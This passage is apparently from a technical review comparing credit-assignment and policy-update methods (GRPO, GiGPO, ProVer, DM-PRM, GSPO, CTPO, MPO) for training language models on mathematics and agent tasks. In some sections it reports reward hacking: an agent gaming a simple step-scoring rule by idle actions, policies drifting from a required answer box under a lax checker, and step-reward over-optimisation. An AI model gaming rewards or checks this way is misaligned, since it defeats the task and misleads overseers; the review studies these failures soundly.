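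Singh and colleagues preregistered each study, fixing its hypotheses, main comparisons and margins of equivalence before running it. They kept the plans in their own files rather than in a public registry, so the evidence for the timing is the files' dates. They last changed 27 of the 34 plans before the first main run, and in six of the other seven they changed only comments after it.

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics problems with numeric answers. Accuracy is the share of correct answers across eight samples for each of 200 held-out problems. The baseline, outcome-only GRPO, rewards only the final answer.

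Step rewards with four continuations per cut were 1.5 percentage points ahead of the baseline after the same number of updates, averaged over five seeds. They were 14.3 points behind at equal tokens, because the baseline had made 584 updates and the step-reward runs only 50. A later study with twelve new seeds found them 7.8 points behind at equal training time. The gap is smaller at equal time than at equal tokens because a GPU can generate many continuations at once, while the baseline spends most of its time on updates.

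The later study also varied the number of continuations. The last three columns of the table give the difference in accuracy from outcome-only GRPO, in percentage points.

| Continuations per cut | Share of tokens | Updates within the token budget | Equal updates | Equal tokens | Equal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 163 | +1.4 | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| 2 | 83% | 92 | +1.8 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 4 | 91% | 50 | +1.0 | −14.9 | −7.8 |

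Using fewer continuations narrows the gap but does not close it. This loses little precision, because the randomness of the continuations accounts for only about 4% of the mean squared size of the update when $k=4$. Most of the noise comes from other sources, such as which responses are sampled from the policy.

Part of the deficit comes from a limit of 380 tokens per response, which cut off 73% of the model's initial responses. The model therefore had to learn to finish within the limit in every run, and it learned this better in runs with more updates. By the end of the token budget, the limit still cut off 67% of responses in the runs with four continuations, compared with 22% for the baseline. With a limit of 768 tokens, the deficit at equal tokens fell to 6.6 points. Three Qwen3 models, also with a 768-token limit, had deficits of 8 to 10 points.

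### An unstable run with well-aimed credit

The evidence on stability comes from a separate experiment, in which Singh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for only 32 updates at a learning rate ten times as high. They rescaled the step credit and multiplied it by a weight $\alpha$ before adding it to the GRPO advantage. Over 14 seeds, final accuracy with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 was within three points of the baseline's. With a weight of 5, it was 12.4 points lower over eight seeds.

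The high-weight runs became unstable. Their accuracy fell from 25% to 12%, and their KL divergence from the starting model was about 30 times that of the low-weight runs. Their entropy rose from 0.21 to 0.58, while entropy in the low-weight runs rose only from 0.18 to 0.20. The high-weight runs meet the entropy criterion for divergence in *Unlocking the Critic*.

Yet the step rewards still pushed the model in a direction that would increase accuracy. Singh and colleagues used separate samples to estimate the direction that would increase accuracy most. They compared it with the part of the update that step rewards can produce but reweighting whole responses cannot. The cosine between the two directions, which is 1 if they match and 0 if they are unrelated, averaged 0.84 at the start and stayed between 0.97 and 1.00 in the high-weight runs while accuracy fell. It was about zero when they shuffled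 the credits within each response.

Accurate credit assignment was therefore not enough to keep training stable. Singh and colleagues consider the rise in entropy and KL consistent with over-optimisation of the step reward. The cosine describes the gradient before the optimiser rescales it, and does not measure how far each update moves the policy. Singh and colleagues also trained on random samples but measured accuracy by choosing the most likely token at each position, so the training and evaluation objectives differed slightly.

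*Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhangyi and colleagues, 2026) makes a stability claim about the reward model itself. Its Hierarchical Reward Model scores both single reasoning steps and runs of consecutive steps. Scoring steps together helps when a later step corrects an earlier mistake. Wang and colleagues also merge neighbouring steps in solutions generated by tree search, which gives more varied training data with little extra computation. They report better "stability and reliability in evaluation" than an ordinary process reward model. A policy could still be unstable when the reward model scores solutions consistently, as the high-weight runs illustrate.

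### Critics and reused samples

A learned critic removes the need to sample continuations. Singh and colleagues trained a linear model to predict success from the policy's internal states, and refitted it at each iteration. In one version, each segment's credit was the change in predicted success, while in the other the prediction was a baseline for the final reward.

Over 24 seeds, the first version finished 0.4 points behind outcome-only GRPO at equal tokens, a difference that could easily be chance, and the second finished 0.7 points ahead. Fitting the critic made training take about 23% longer, and at equal time the two versions were 1.2 and 0.7 points behind. The critic also predicted success much less accurately than estimates from four continuations, with a squared error of 0.057 compared with 0.010.

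Another way to save compute is to learn more from each sample. VinePPO, a 2025 method, replaces PPO's critic with continuations sampled from every reasoning step and makes several updates on each batch. Kazemnejad and colleagues reported that it reached PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time and was more accurate than GRPO. Singh and colleagues tested a similar variant and another that trains on the continuations as well as the original responses.

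The study used the 768-token limit and eight seeds, and gave each method as much training time as outcome-only GRPO needed to use up its token budget.

| Method | Difference from outcome-only GRPO (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Step rewards, four continuations | −3.3 | −4.3 to −2.4 |
| Step rewards, one continuation | −1.1 | −2.8 to +0.5 |
| VinePPO-style variant | −1.1 | −1.7 to −0.4 |
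| Training on the continuations too | −5.2 | −6.3 to −4.1 |

None of the methods beat the baseline, though step rewards with a single continuation might match it. Training on the continuations did worst because each iteration took 45 seconds, compared with 6 for the baseline.

These results do not refute VinePPO, which samples nine continuations at each reasoning step, starts from models already fine-tuned on the task and uses a KL penalty. Singh and colleagues did none of this, and their fixed cuts can fall in the middle of a step. Their matched-compute tests of step rewards also cover only Qwen models, mathematics and fairly short training. The results also do not rule out sources of credit that need less compute, such as P2T's gradients.

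The same project shows that some reported gains are small compared with the effects of ordinary tuning. Doubling the baseline's learning rate raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy by 1.9 points but lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's by about three.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Step credit has done better with agents, which act in an environment over many turns. Two common tests are ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as putting a hot cup in a cabinet, and WebShop, a simulated shop where the agent must buy a product that fits a description. An ALFWorld episode can take 50 actions, and the agent learns only at the end whether it succeeded.

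Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, introduced GiGPO, which combines two advantages. The episode-level advantage $A^E$ is GRPO's, computed from whole attempts at the same task. For the step-level advantage $A^S$, GiGPO finds moments when the agent was in the same state, such as the same page of search results, and compares the actions it took there. Each action has a discounted return,

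$$R_t=\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}r_k,\qquad A^S_t=\frac{R_t-\mathrm{mean}(R\text{ from the same state})}{F},$$

where $F$ is either the standard deviation of those returns or simply 1. As *State2State* (2026) writes the combination,

$$A_t=A^E+\omega A^S_t,$$

and the weight $\omega$ sets how much the step-level comparison counts.

Suppose an agent opens the wrong product from a results page, goes back, opens the right one and buys it, for a reward of 1. In another attempt, it clicks "next page" and never finds the product. With $\gamma=0.95$, the returns are $0.95^3=0.86$ for opening the wrong product, 0.95 for opening the right one and 0 for "next page". Their mean is 0.60, so with $F=1$ the step advantages are about +0.25, +0.35 and −0.60. The order is correct, but opening the wrong product still gets positive credit because the agent recovered, and only discounting ranks it below opening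 the right one.

A state that occurs only once has nothing to compare with, so its step advantage is zero. GiGPO also gets no signal from the outcomes when every attempt fails. But it needs no extra text from the policy, so a comparison at equal updates already matches token use. Feng and colleagues put the added time below 0.002%.

*VETTA* (2026) lists success rates for Qwen2.5-1.5B of 72.8% with GRPO and 86.1% with GiGPO on ALFWorld. On WebShop, the rates are 56.8% with GRPO and 67.4% with GiGPO. Both algorithms use the same outcomes, so GiGPO's gains come from how it assigns credit, not from new judgements about the steps.

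### Sampling only around a promising segment

GiGPO's advantage has been less consistent with newer models. In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) found that GiGPO gave smaller gains on ALFWorld with Qwen3.5. On WebShop, the larger of their two models did worse with GiGPO than with GRPO. Their method, ProVer, returns to Monte Carlo estimates but uses far fewer of them.

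ProVer applies only to tasks on which one, two or three of eight attempts succeed. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini by default, compares a successful attempt with the failed ones and proposes a segment of up to four actions that may have made the difference. ProVer then restores the environment to its state just before the segment and just after it, and runs eight new attempts from each point. If two of the eight attempts from before the segment succeed and six of the eight from after it succeed, the estimated benefit is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. ProVer adds this to the advantage of every token the policy wrote in the segment. If the estimate is zero or negative, ProVer leaves the GRPO advantages unchanged.

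The judge only chooses which segments to evaluate, and actual outcomes determine the size of the reward. But ignoring negative estimates introduces a bias, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a segment makes no difference, and the policy succeeds a quarter of the time whether it continues from the segment's start or its end. The estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.22, and keeping only its positive values gives the segment an average bonus of roughly 0.09.

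The table shows success rates in percent. The second row is a control in which GRPO gets as many extra attempts as ProVer uses for its estimates. SPO-chain estimates the chance of success at fixed points in every successful attempt on the same kinds of task.

| Method | ALFWorld, 2B model | WebShop, 2B model | ALFWorld, 4B model | WebShop, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 84.08 | 42.53 | 93.78 | 45.67 |
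| GRPO with extra attempts | 84.05 | 39.00 | 93.28 | 44.93 |
| GiGPO | 85.82 | 44.60 | 97.01 | 40.87 |
| SPO-chain | 75.87 | 47.80 | 94.28 | 47.47 |
| ProVer | 90.80 | 47.67 | 98.26 | 47.93 |

ProVer beats GRPO in every column, and the control shows that extra attempts alone do not explain the gains. On ALFWorld, however, the differences are only about nine and six games out of 134. The figures average three evaluation runs, so they do not show how much retraining the models with other seeds would change the results.

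The choice of segment matters. With the 4B model, choosing the segment at random gave 94.0% on ALFWorld, about the same as GRPO, and 42.4% on WebShop, lower than GRPO.

Jung and colleagues measured most of the extra resources ProVer uses. For the 4B model, ProVer generated 2.4% more tokens per update than GRPO on ALFWorld and 11.6% more on WebShop, while SPO-chain generated 78% more on ALFWorld. An update took 10% longer with ProVer on ALFWorld, and the judge cost about $4 over the 100 updates on ALFWorld and $11 on WebShop. The control matches the number of attempts but not the training time, though the 10% difference in time is much smaller than the threefold difference in Singh and colleagues' experiments.

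### Asking a model about every step

Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, avoid continuations altogether. Their method, DM-PRM, uses a closed commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. After an episode, this model receives the task, a log of the actions and the outcome. It then estimates the probability $p_k$ that step $k$ made progress. DM-PRM standardises these scores and adds them to the advantage from the underlying algorithm:

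$$A_k=A^{\mathrm{RL}}_k+w\,\frac{p_k-\mu}{\max(\sigma,0.1)}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for all steps in the group, and $w$ is a weight. With a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a step that scores 0.45 gets a credit of +1.5, and a step that scores 0.06 gets −0.45. Steps receive this credit even when every attempt at a task fails, which happened for 9 of 16 tasks in the first ALFWorld iteration and 14 of 16 in WebShop.

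Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for 150 iterations. The table gives success rates in percent, with standard deviations over two or three training runs, but the GraphGPO baseline, which compares states linked in a graph, had only one run on ALFWorld.

| Method | ALFWorld, rooms seen in training | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 ± 3.6 | 63.7 ± 8.6 | 59.1 ± 1.0 |
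| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0 ± 3.4 | 92.9 ± 1.4 | 72.2 ± 0.7 |
| GiGPO | 86.3 ± 3.1 | 86.6 ± 1.1 | 66.1 ± 7.6 |
| GiGPO with DM-PRM | 91.3 ± 3.1 | 93.5 ± 1.9 | 69.6 ± 4.1 |
| GraphGPO | 88.6 | 88.3 | 73.8 ± 3.3 |
| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | 94.0 ± 1.3 | 93.6 ± 4.0 | 75.9 ± 2.2 |

The gains over GRPO are large, even after accounting for the time and money spent on scoring. Scoring took less than 2% of the training time and cost about $19 per ALFWorld run. Agents trained with DM-PRM also finished their tasks in fewer steps, so whole runs took 8% to 14% less time than with GRPO. At equal training time, DM-PRM's advantage would therefore be slightly larger than the table shows.

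The evidence on stability is mixed. In new rooms, results varied much less between runs with DM-PRM than with GRPO alone, but in familiar rooms the spread was almost the same.

The WebShop figures need some caution because most of the test goals also occur in training. On goals kept out of training, success rose from 69.2% to 77.0%, with one run per method. The comparison with GRPO also doesn't isolate the effect of reward granularity, because the decision model adds new judgements about quality, and the question it is given on ALFWorld describes what a useful household action looks like.

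DM-PRM changes the objective, so a badly designed step credit can teach the wrong behaviour. In WebShop, an untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so purchases scored 0.08 on average and searches 0.46. In a pilot run that compared every step with the same average, the agent learned to buy less often, and purchases fell from 39 to 23 per 128 episodes in three iterations. Fan and colleagues corrected this by comparing each action only with others of its kind, such as purchases with purchases. They also reduced the step credit's weight from 1 to 0.3, because at 1 it dominated the updates and the agent learned to buy late.

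A simple scoring rule failed more badly. It gave 1 to any valid action that had an effect and did not repeat an earlier step. The agent learned to look around and check its inventory, which satisfied the rule but did not help complete the task. After 60 iterations it succeeded in 11.4% of familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for GRPO and 72.1% for DM-PRM. Each method was run once.

### Why agents may gain more

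Step-level rewards have more room to help in long tasks, where a single success or failure would otherwise be the only feedback on up to 50 actions, many of which may have done nothing. Actions are also clearer units than parts of a mathematical solution, because each one ends at a definite point and often has a visible effect. A judge can tell, for example, that the agent opened a fridge or returned to a room it had already searched.

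Comparisons also take less computation in simulated environments. GiGPO can reuse states that recur, and ProVer can restore an exact state, though a live website might not allow a state to be restored. Better steps can also shorten an episode, which helps offset the computation used for scoring. Mathematical solutions offer fewer of these reductions, because two solutions rarely share exactly the same intermediate text.

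But step credit does not always help on long tasks. With the 2B model on ALFWorld, SPO-chain finished eight points below GRPO despite its extra sampling. The successful agent methods also take less compute than Singh and colleagues' step rewards, since they sample at few points or none. No experiment here changes only the type of task while keeping the source of the credit and the compute used for it fixed, so the reason for the better results remains uncertain.

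### What carries over to preference training

Preference training has no checker, but a reward model could score the finished continuations instead. This would avoid scoring unfinished text, which ordinary reward models do badly. The continuations would still make up about 91% of the generated tokens in the same set-up, and the reward model would have to process them all. Any flaw in the reward model would also affect the step rewards.

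GiGPO is hard to apply to a single written answer because the state is all the text so far, and two answers to the same prompt usually diverge within a few words. It is better suited to assistants that use tools, because different conversations can reach the same file or web page.

Using a model to judge each sentence is easier to transfer to preference training. But DM-PRM's judge is told whether the episode succeeded, and the checked outcome still provides part of the advantage. In preference training, models would supply both the sentence judgements and the overall score, and they may share a bias, such as favouring confident language. The simple rule's failure shows how quickly a policy can exploit a flawed step reward, even when a checker still supplies the final reward.

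Over-optimisation would also be harder to notice. Singh and colleagues could see the problem in their high-weight runs because accuracy fell. A developer with only a reward-model score might see KL and entropy rise along with the score and think the run was succeeding. Even a checker can be misleading. Singh and colleagues' default checker accepted answers outside the required box, and some policies gradually stopped using the box, so the researchers retrained the affected runs with a stricter checker.

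The matched-compute protocol doesn't require an answer checker, so it can also be used in preference experiments. Researchers can give every method the same tokens and GPU time, then use human judges or a held-out reward model to compare the final models. Matching compute matters most for methods with large overheads, such as S2T-RLHF.

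## Coarser policy updates as another route to stability

Most methods that address the mismatch between one score per response and one update per token make the reward finer. Researchers can instead keep the single score and make the update coarser by treating a group of tokens or the whole response as one action.

### Groups of tokens as single actions

*MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) groups consecutive tokens into macro actions, each of which PPO treats as one decision. The policy still generates one token at a time, but the critic makes one prediction per macro action. The tokens within a macro action share one advantage, and PPO limits the change in their joint probability.

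They tried four ways of grouping tokens:

- Fixed groups contain $n$ tokens each. This was the default.
- Random groups contain 2, 3, 5 or 10 tokens.
- Grammatical groups are phrases of at most five tokens, taken from a parse of the text.
- Perplexity groups grow until the next token would make the group less predictable on average.

All four gave higher reward-model scores than ordinary PPO on summaries of Reddit posts.

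Treating each group of $n$ tokens as one decision reduces the number of decisions from $T$ to $T/n$, so the final score has more effect on the training signal for early text. With $\lambda=0.95$, groups of five shorten a distance of 100 tokens to 20 decisions and raise the weight of the final error from $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$ to $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$.

Chai and colleagues argue that fewer decisions also reduce the variance of the gradient. But if every token has the same advantage, grouping tokens leaves the basic policy gradient unchanged, because the gradient of a group's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' gradients. The benefit must come from the critic, the advantage estimates or the limit on each update. Setting $\lambda=1$ would also carry the full score to early tokens, so some of the benefit may not require macro actions.

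The experiments date from 2024 and used Google's Gemma models. The table compares macro actions with ordinary PPO. The last two columns show how often GPT-4 and human judges preferred the macro-action policy.

| Task | Parameters | Reward score, PPO | Reward score, macro actions | GPT-4 (%) | Humans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 2 billion | 0.84 | 1.41 | 78 | 74 |
| Summaries | 7 billion | 1.90 | 2.47 | 86 | 69 |
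| Dialogue | 2 billion | 1.31 | 1.55 | 58 | 52 |
| Dialogue | 7 billion | 1.05 | 1.24 | 72 | 56 |

Each comparison used only 50 prompts, so the win rates have standard errors of five to seven points. The evidence is strong for summaries and much weaker for dialogue, especially with human judges. Learning was also faster, with the smaller model needing 1,700 updates on summaries to reach the score that ordinary PPO reached in 3,700.

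The best group size varied with the task and the evaluation method. On summaries, the reward-model score was highest when the whole response was a single action, but groups of five did best in GPT-4's evaluation. In dialogue, groups of ten scored highest.

Chai and colleagues report a smaller $L_2$ norm (overall size) of the advantages as evidence of stability. This may be partly because there were fewer decisions. If the norm covers all decisions in a response, a fifth as many decisions would cut it by more than half even if each advantage stayed the same size.

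### One ratio for the whole response

Developers often split a large batch of responses into mini-batches and update the policy after each one. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving more weight to responses that the new policy is more likely to write:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[f(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)}\,f(y)\right].$$

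The exact weight $W$ is a product of token ratios:

$$W=\prod_{t=1}^{T}w_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Over thousands of tokens, this product can become enormous or almost zero. PPO and GRPO avoid the problem by using only $w_t$ at each token. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that these separate ratios add noise that builds up over long responses. Their algorithm, GSPO, replaces them with their geometric mean:

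$$s=W^{1/T}=\exp\left(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log w_t\right).$$

Every token in the response then has the same weight, and GSPO's limit on updates keeps or drops the response as a whole.

Suppose four tokens have ratios of 1.5, 0.7, 1.1 and 0.9. GRPO multiplies each token's advantage by its own ratio, unless the limit drops the token. The product of the ratios is about 1.04 and its fourth root about 1.01, so GSPO would weight all four tokens by about 1.01. Averaging reduces the variation more in longer responses. If the logarithms of the ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, their average has a standard deviation of 0.01 over 100 tokens and 0.001 over 10,000.

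GSPO therefore needs much narrower limits. Zheng and colleagues allowed its ratio to fall 0.0003 below 1 or rise 0.0004 above 1, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO's token ratios. The four-token response's ratio of 1.01 exceeds GSPO's upper limit, so GSPO would drop the response if its advantage were positive.

"Group Sequence Policy Optimization" also objects that each token ratio relies on a single sample from the next-token distribution. The same objection applies to GSPO, because each response is a single sample from the distribution of responses. A stronger argument for GSPO is that it averages out noise in the token ratios.

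### Evidence from mixture-of-experts models

GSPO's clearest advantage is in mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. In a 48-layer Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, Zheng and colleagues found that about 10% of the experts used for a given response changed after each update. A token's probability can then jump because different parameters computed it.

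GRPO did not converge properly on this model without Routing Replay, a technique that records which experts the old policy used and reuses them in the new policy when computing ratios. GSPO trained stably without it. With the same compute, GSPO also outperformed GRPO with Routing Replay on mathematics and programming, despite dropping about a hundred times as many tokens. The evidence consists of training curves, with no reported spread between seeds.

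Both algorithms used one reward per response, so the improvement did not come from finer rewards. Averaging cancels changes that vary from token to token, but it does not remove a shift in the same direction across most tokens.

Five months later, the same team gave a partial defence of token ratios. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, wrote each ratio as $w_t=1+\delta_t$, which gives

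$$W=\prod_t(1+\delta_t)\approx1+\sum_t\delta_t.$$

Therefore, when the changes are small, an update based on token ratios approximates the exact sequence-level update. If every ratio is 1.01, the exact weight for ten tokens is 1.105 and the approximation is 1.10. For 100 tokens, the exact weight is 2.70 and the approximation is 2.00.

The approximation can fail because of staleness, which is the difference between the current policy and the one that generated the responses. It can also fail because the software that generates text and the software that trains the model differ numerically, so they can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

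Zheng and colleagues tested this on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, with a pass-or-fail reward for each mathematics answer. With one update per batch, a basic policy gradient that corrected for the software mismatch was the most stable method. Without the correction, training quickly collapsed. With two or four updates per batch, training collapsed early unless it used both Routing Replay and limits on the token ratios. However, *PR2* (2026) points out that the routes stored by Routing Replay become outdated after a few updates.

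These runs show that training with token-level updates can be stable when each response gets a single score. They did not include GSPO, so they don't show which approach is more stable. Dividing the loss by response length also kept training stable but gave worse results, which is relevant to GSPO because its gradient includes the same division.

### Problems with averaging the ratios

The geometric mean removes information about length. If the four-token pattern above repeats 100 times, the exact weight rises from 1.04 to about 48, but GSPO's ratio stays at 1.01. *VESPO* (2026) and *ReSPO* (2026) both criticise GSPO for treating such responses alike. As responses get longer, GSPO's correction becomes weaker relative to the exact one.

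A few tokens can still decide whether GSPO uses a response. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) derives when a short run of changed tokens pushes the response's ratio past its limit. With an upper margin of 0.0004, one token with a ratio of 1.5 is enough in a 1,000-token response whose other tokens all have a ratio of 1. If the advantage is positive, GSPO then drops all 1,000 tokens. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that large changes in opposite directions can also cancel, which keeps the response within the limits.

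*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) also reports instability with GSPO, with several runs diverging partway through training. GSPO's performance did, however, depend little on the exact clipping limits, an advantage over GRPO-style methods.

*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes CTPO, which uses a ratio between the two extremes. At token $t$, CTPO multiplies the ratios of all tokens up to and including $t$. This corrects for how likely the new policy was to reach that point, and leaves out later ratios that would only add noise. The product varies more at later tokens, so CTPO widens its limits in proportion to $\sqrt t$.

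They compared the three methods on competition mathematics, with models that could run Python code. The settings were the same apart from the ratios and their limits. The table gives average accuracy in percent over four competitions.

| Model | GRPO | GSPO | CTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 43.2 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.6 | 55.5 | 58.8 |

GSPO's advantage over GRPO shrinks from 4.5 points with the smaller model to 0.9 with the larger one. CTPO's lead over GSPO with the larger model comes almost entirely from how it sets its limits, since with fixed limits it scored 55.7%, only 0.2 points above GSPO. These results don't include any measure of the spread between training runs.

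### Matching the units of credit and update

Shen and colleagues argue that the ratio and the advantage should apply to units of compatible size. GRPO combines token ratios with an advantage for the whole response, and combining a sequence ratio with token advantages would create the opposite mismatch. Macro actions avoid both mismatches because each macro action has one ratio and one advantage.

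The proof that CTPO's ratio is unbiased assumes that the advantage at a token depends only on the text so far. But in the experiments, Zhang and colleagues used one advantage for the whole response, which also depends on later text. The ratio adjusts for the difference between the old and new policies in the text so far, but the advantage still reflects how the old policy finished the response. The resulting bias is small only while the two policies remain close.

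Even when the units are compatible, the correction may not be exact, because a macro action's ratio covers only the tokens in that group and leaves out changes in the probability of reaching it.

Zheng and colleagues offer a variant, GSPO-token, that keeps GSPO's shared ratio but allows a different advantage at each token. If all the advantages are equal, it gives the same update as GSPO. It would let developers assign credit more finely without bringing back noisy token ratios, but it has the opposite mismatch that Shen and colleagues describe.

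Shen and colleagues identify two methods that adjust rewards and policy updates together. One uses the policy's entropy to set the weight of each token, and the other relies on the stages of a particular generation process. Neither gives a general rule for choosing the units for rewards and updates, which Shen and colleagues call an open problem. They also point out that nobody has systematically studied how separate changes to rewards and updates interact.

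Incompatible units cannot explain every failure. Some runs in *Unlocking the Critic* collapsed or diverged even with one update per batch. In that setting the ratios are all 1, apart from any software mismatch, so their granularity makes no difference.

### Including the next few tokens

An intermediate design gives each token a ratio that also takes account of the tokens just after it. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token-Level Policy Gradients for Complex Reasoning with Large Language Models*, argue that one decision in mathematics or code, such as defining a variable, often takes several tokens. Their method, MPO, replaces PPO's ratio at token $t$ with a weighted geometric mean over $K$ tokens:

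$$\tilde R_t=\exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{K}\beta_n\log w_{t+n-1}\right),\qquad\sum_{n=1}^{K}\beta_n=1.$$

MPO gives later tokens small weights because a plain product of the ratios would vary too much. In the best setting, with $K=5$, the current token's weight is about 0.82 and the next four share the rest. If the current ratio is 1.5 and the others are 1, the combined ratio is about 1.40, so the update is only slightly coarser than PPO's.

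The table shows the share of problems solved on HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems.

| Model | PPO (%) | GRPO (%) | MPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39.0 | 37.2 | 40.3 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen2.5 1.5B | 59.8 | 59.1 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen2.5 7B | 80.5 | 81.1 | 84.1 |

MPO's leads over PPO amount to about two, seven and six problems. MPO also did better in most of the mathematics tests, although on GSM8K the largest model was close to the baseline. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a training step took 30% longer than with PPO, so part of the gain might disappear at equal training time.

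Xu and colleagues report that MPO's ratios varied less and crossed the limits less often, which they interpret as greater stability. Averaging would tend to produce both effects even if the policy were no steadier. Accuracy did not keep improving with more averaging. It was best when later tokens had 10% to 20% of the weight, and fell when they had much more. MPO estimates the probabilities of later tokens with extra prediction modules, whose errors add noise.

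### Steadier updates with the same reward

In the mixture-of-experts experiments, GSPO remained stable without a safeguard that GRPO needed, although both used a single score per response. A coarse reward therefore cannot be the whole cause of instability. It could still contribute, because a steadier update may tolerate noise that better credit assignment would remove.

Coarser updates also don't determine which parts of a response deserve credit. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) gives an example in which two responses share their first eight tokens and differ only in the last. One passes and the other fails, so GRPO makes the same eight tokens more likely in one response and less likely in the other. GSPO does the same, and it would still reinforce the bad sentence in the earlier three-sentence example.

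*HISPO* (2026) similarly objects that GSPO does not distinguish between segments of a response. According to *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026), the shared ratio obscures credit for individual tokens. But a token ratio measures how much the policy has changed at that token, not whether the token helped. GRPO already gives every token in a response the same advantage, so GSPO neither adds nor removes information about credit. PPO's critic can give different macro actions different advantages, but a wrong date still gets the same advantage as the other tokens in its macro action.

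An experiment could separate the two effects by training with either a single reward or segment rewards, and pairing each with token ratios and with segment ratios, at matched compute. It would also need to measure human preference. The evidence for GSPO, CTPO and MPO comes from mathematics and code, and of the experiments on coarser updates described here, only those of Chai and colleagues included human judges.
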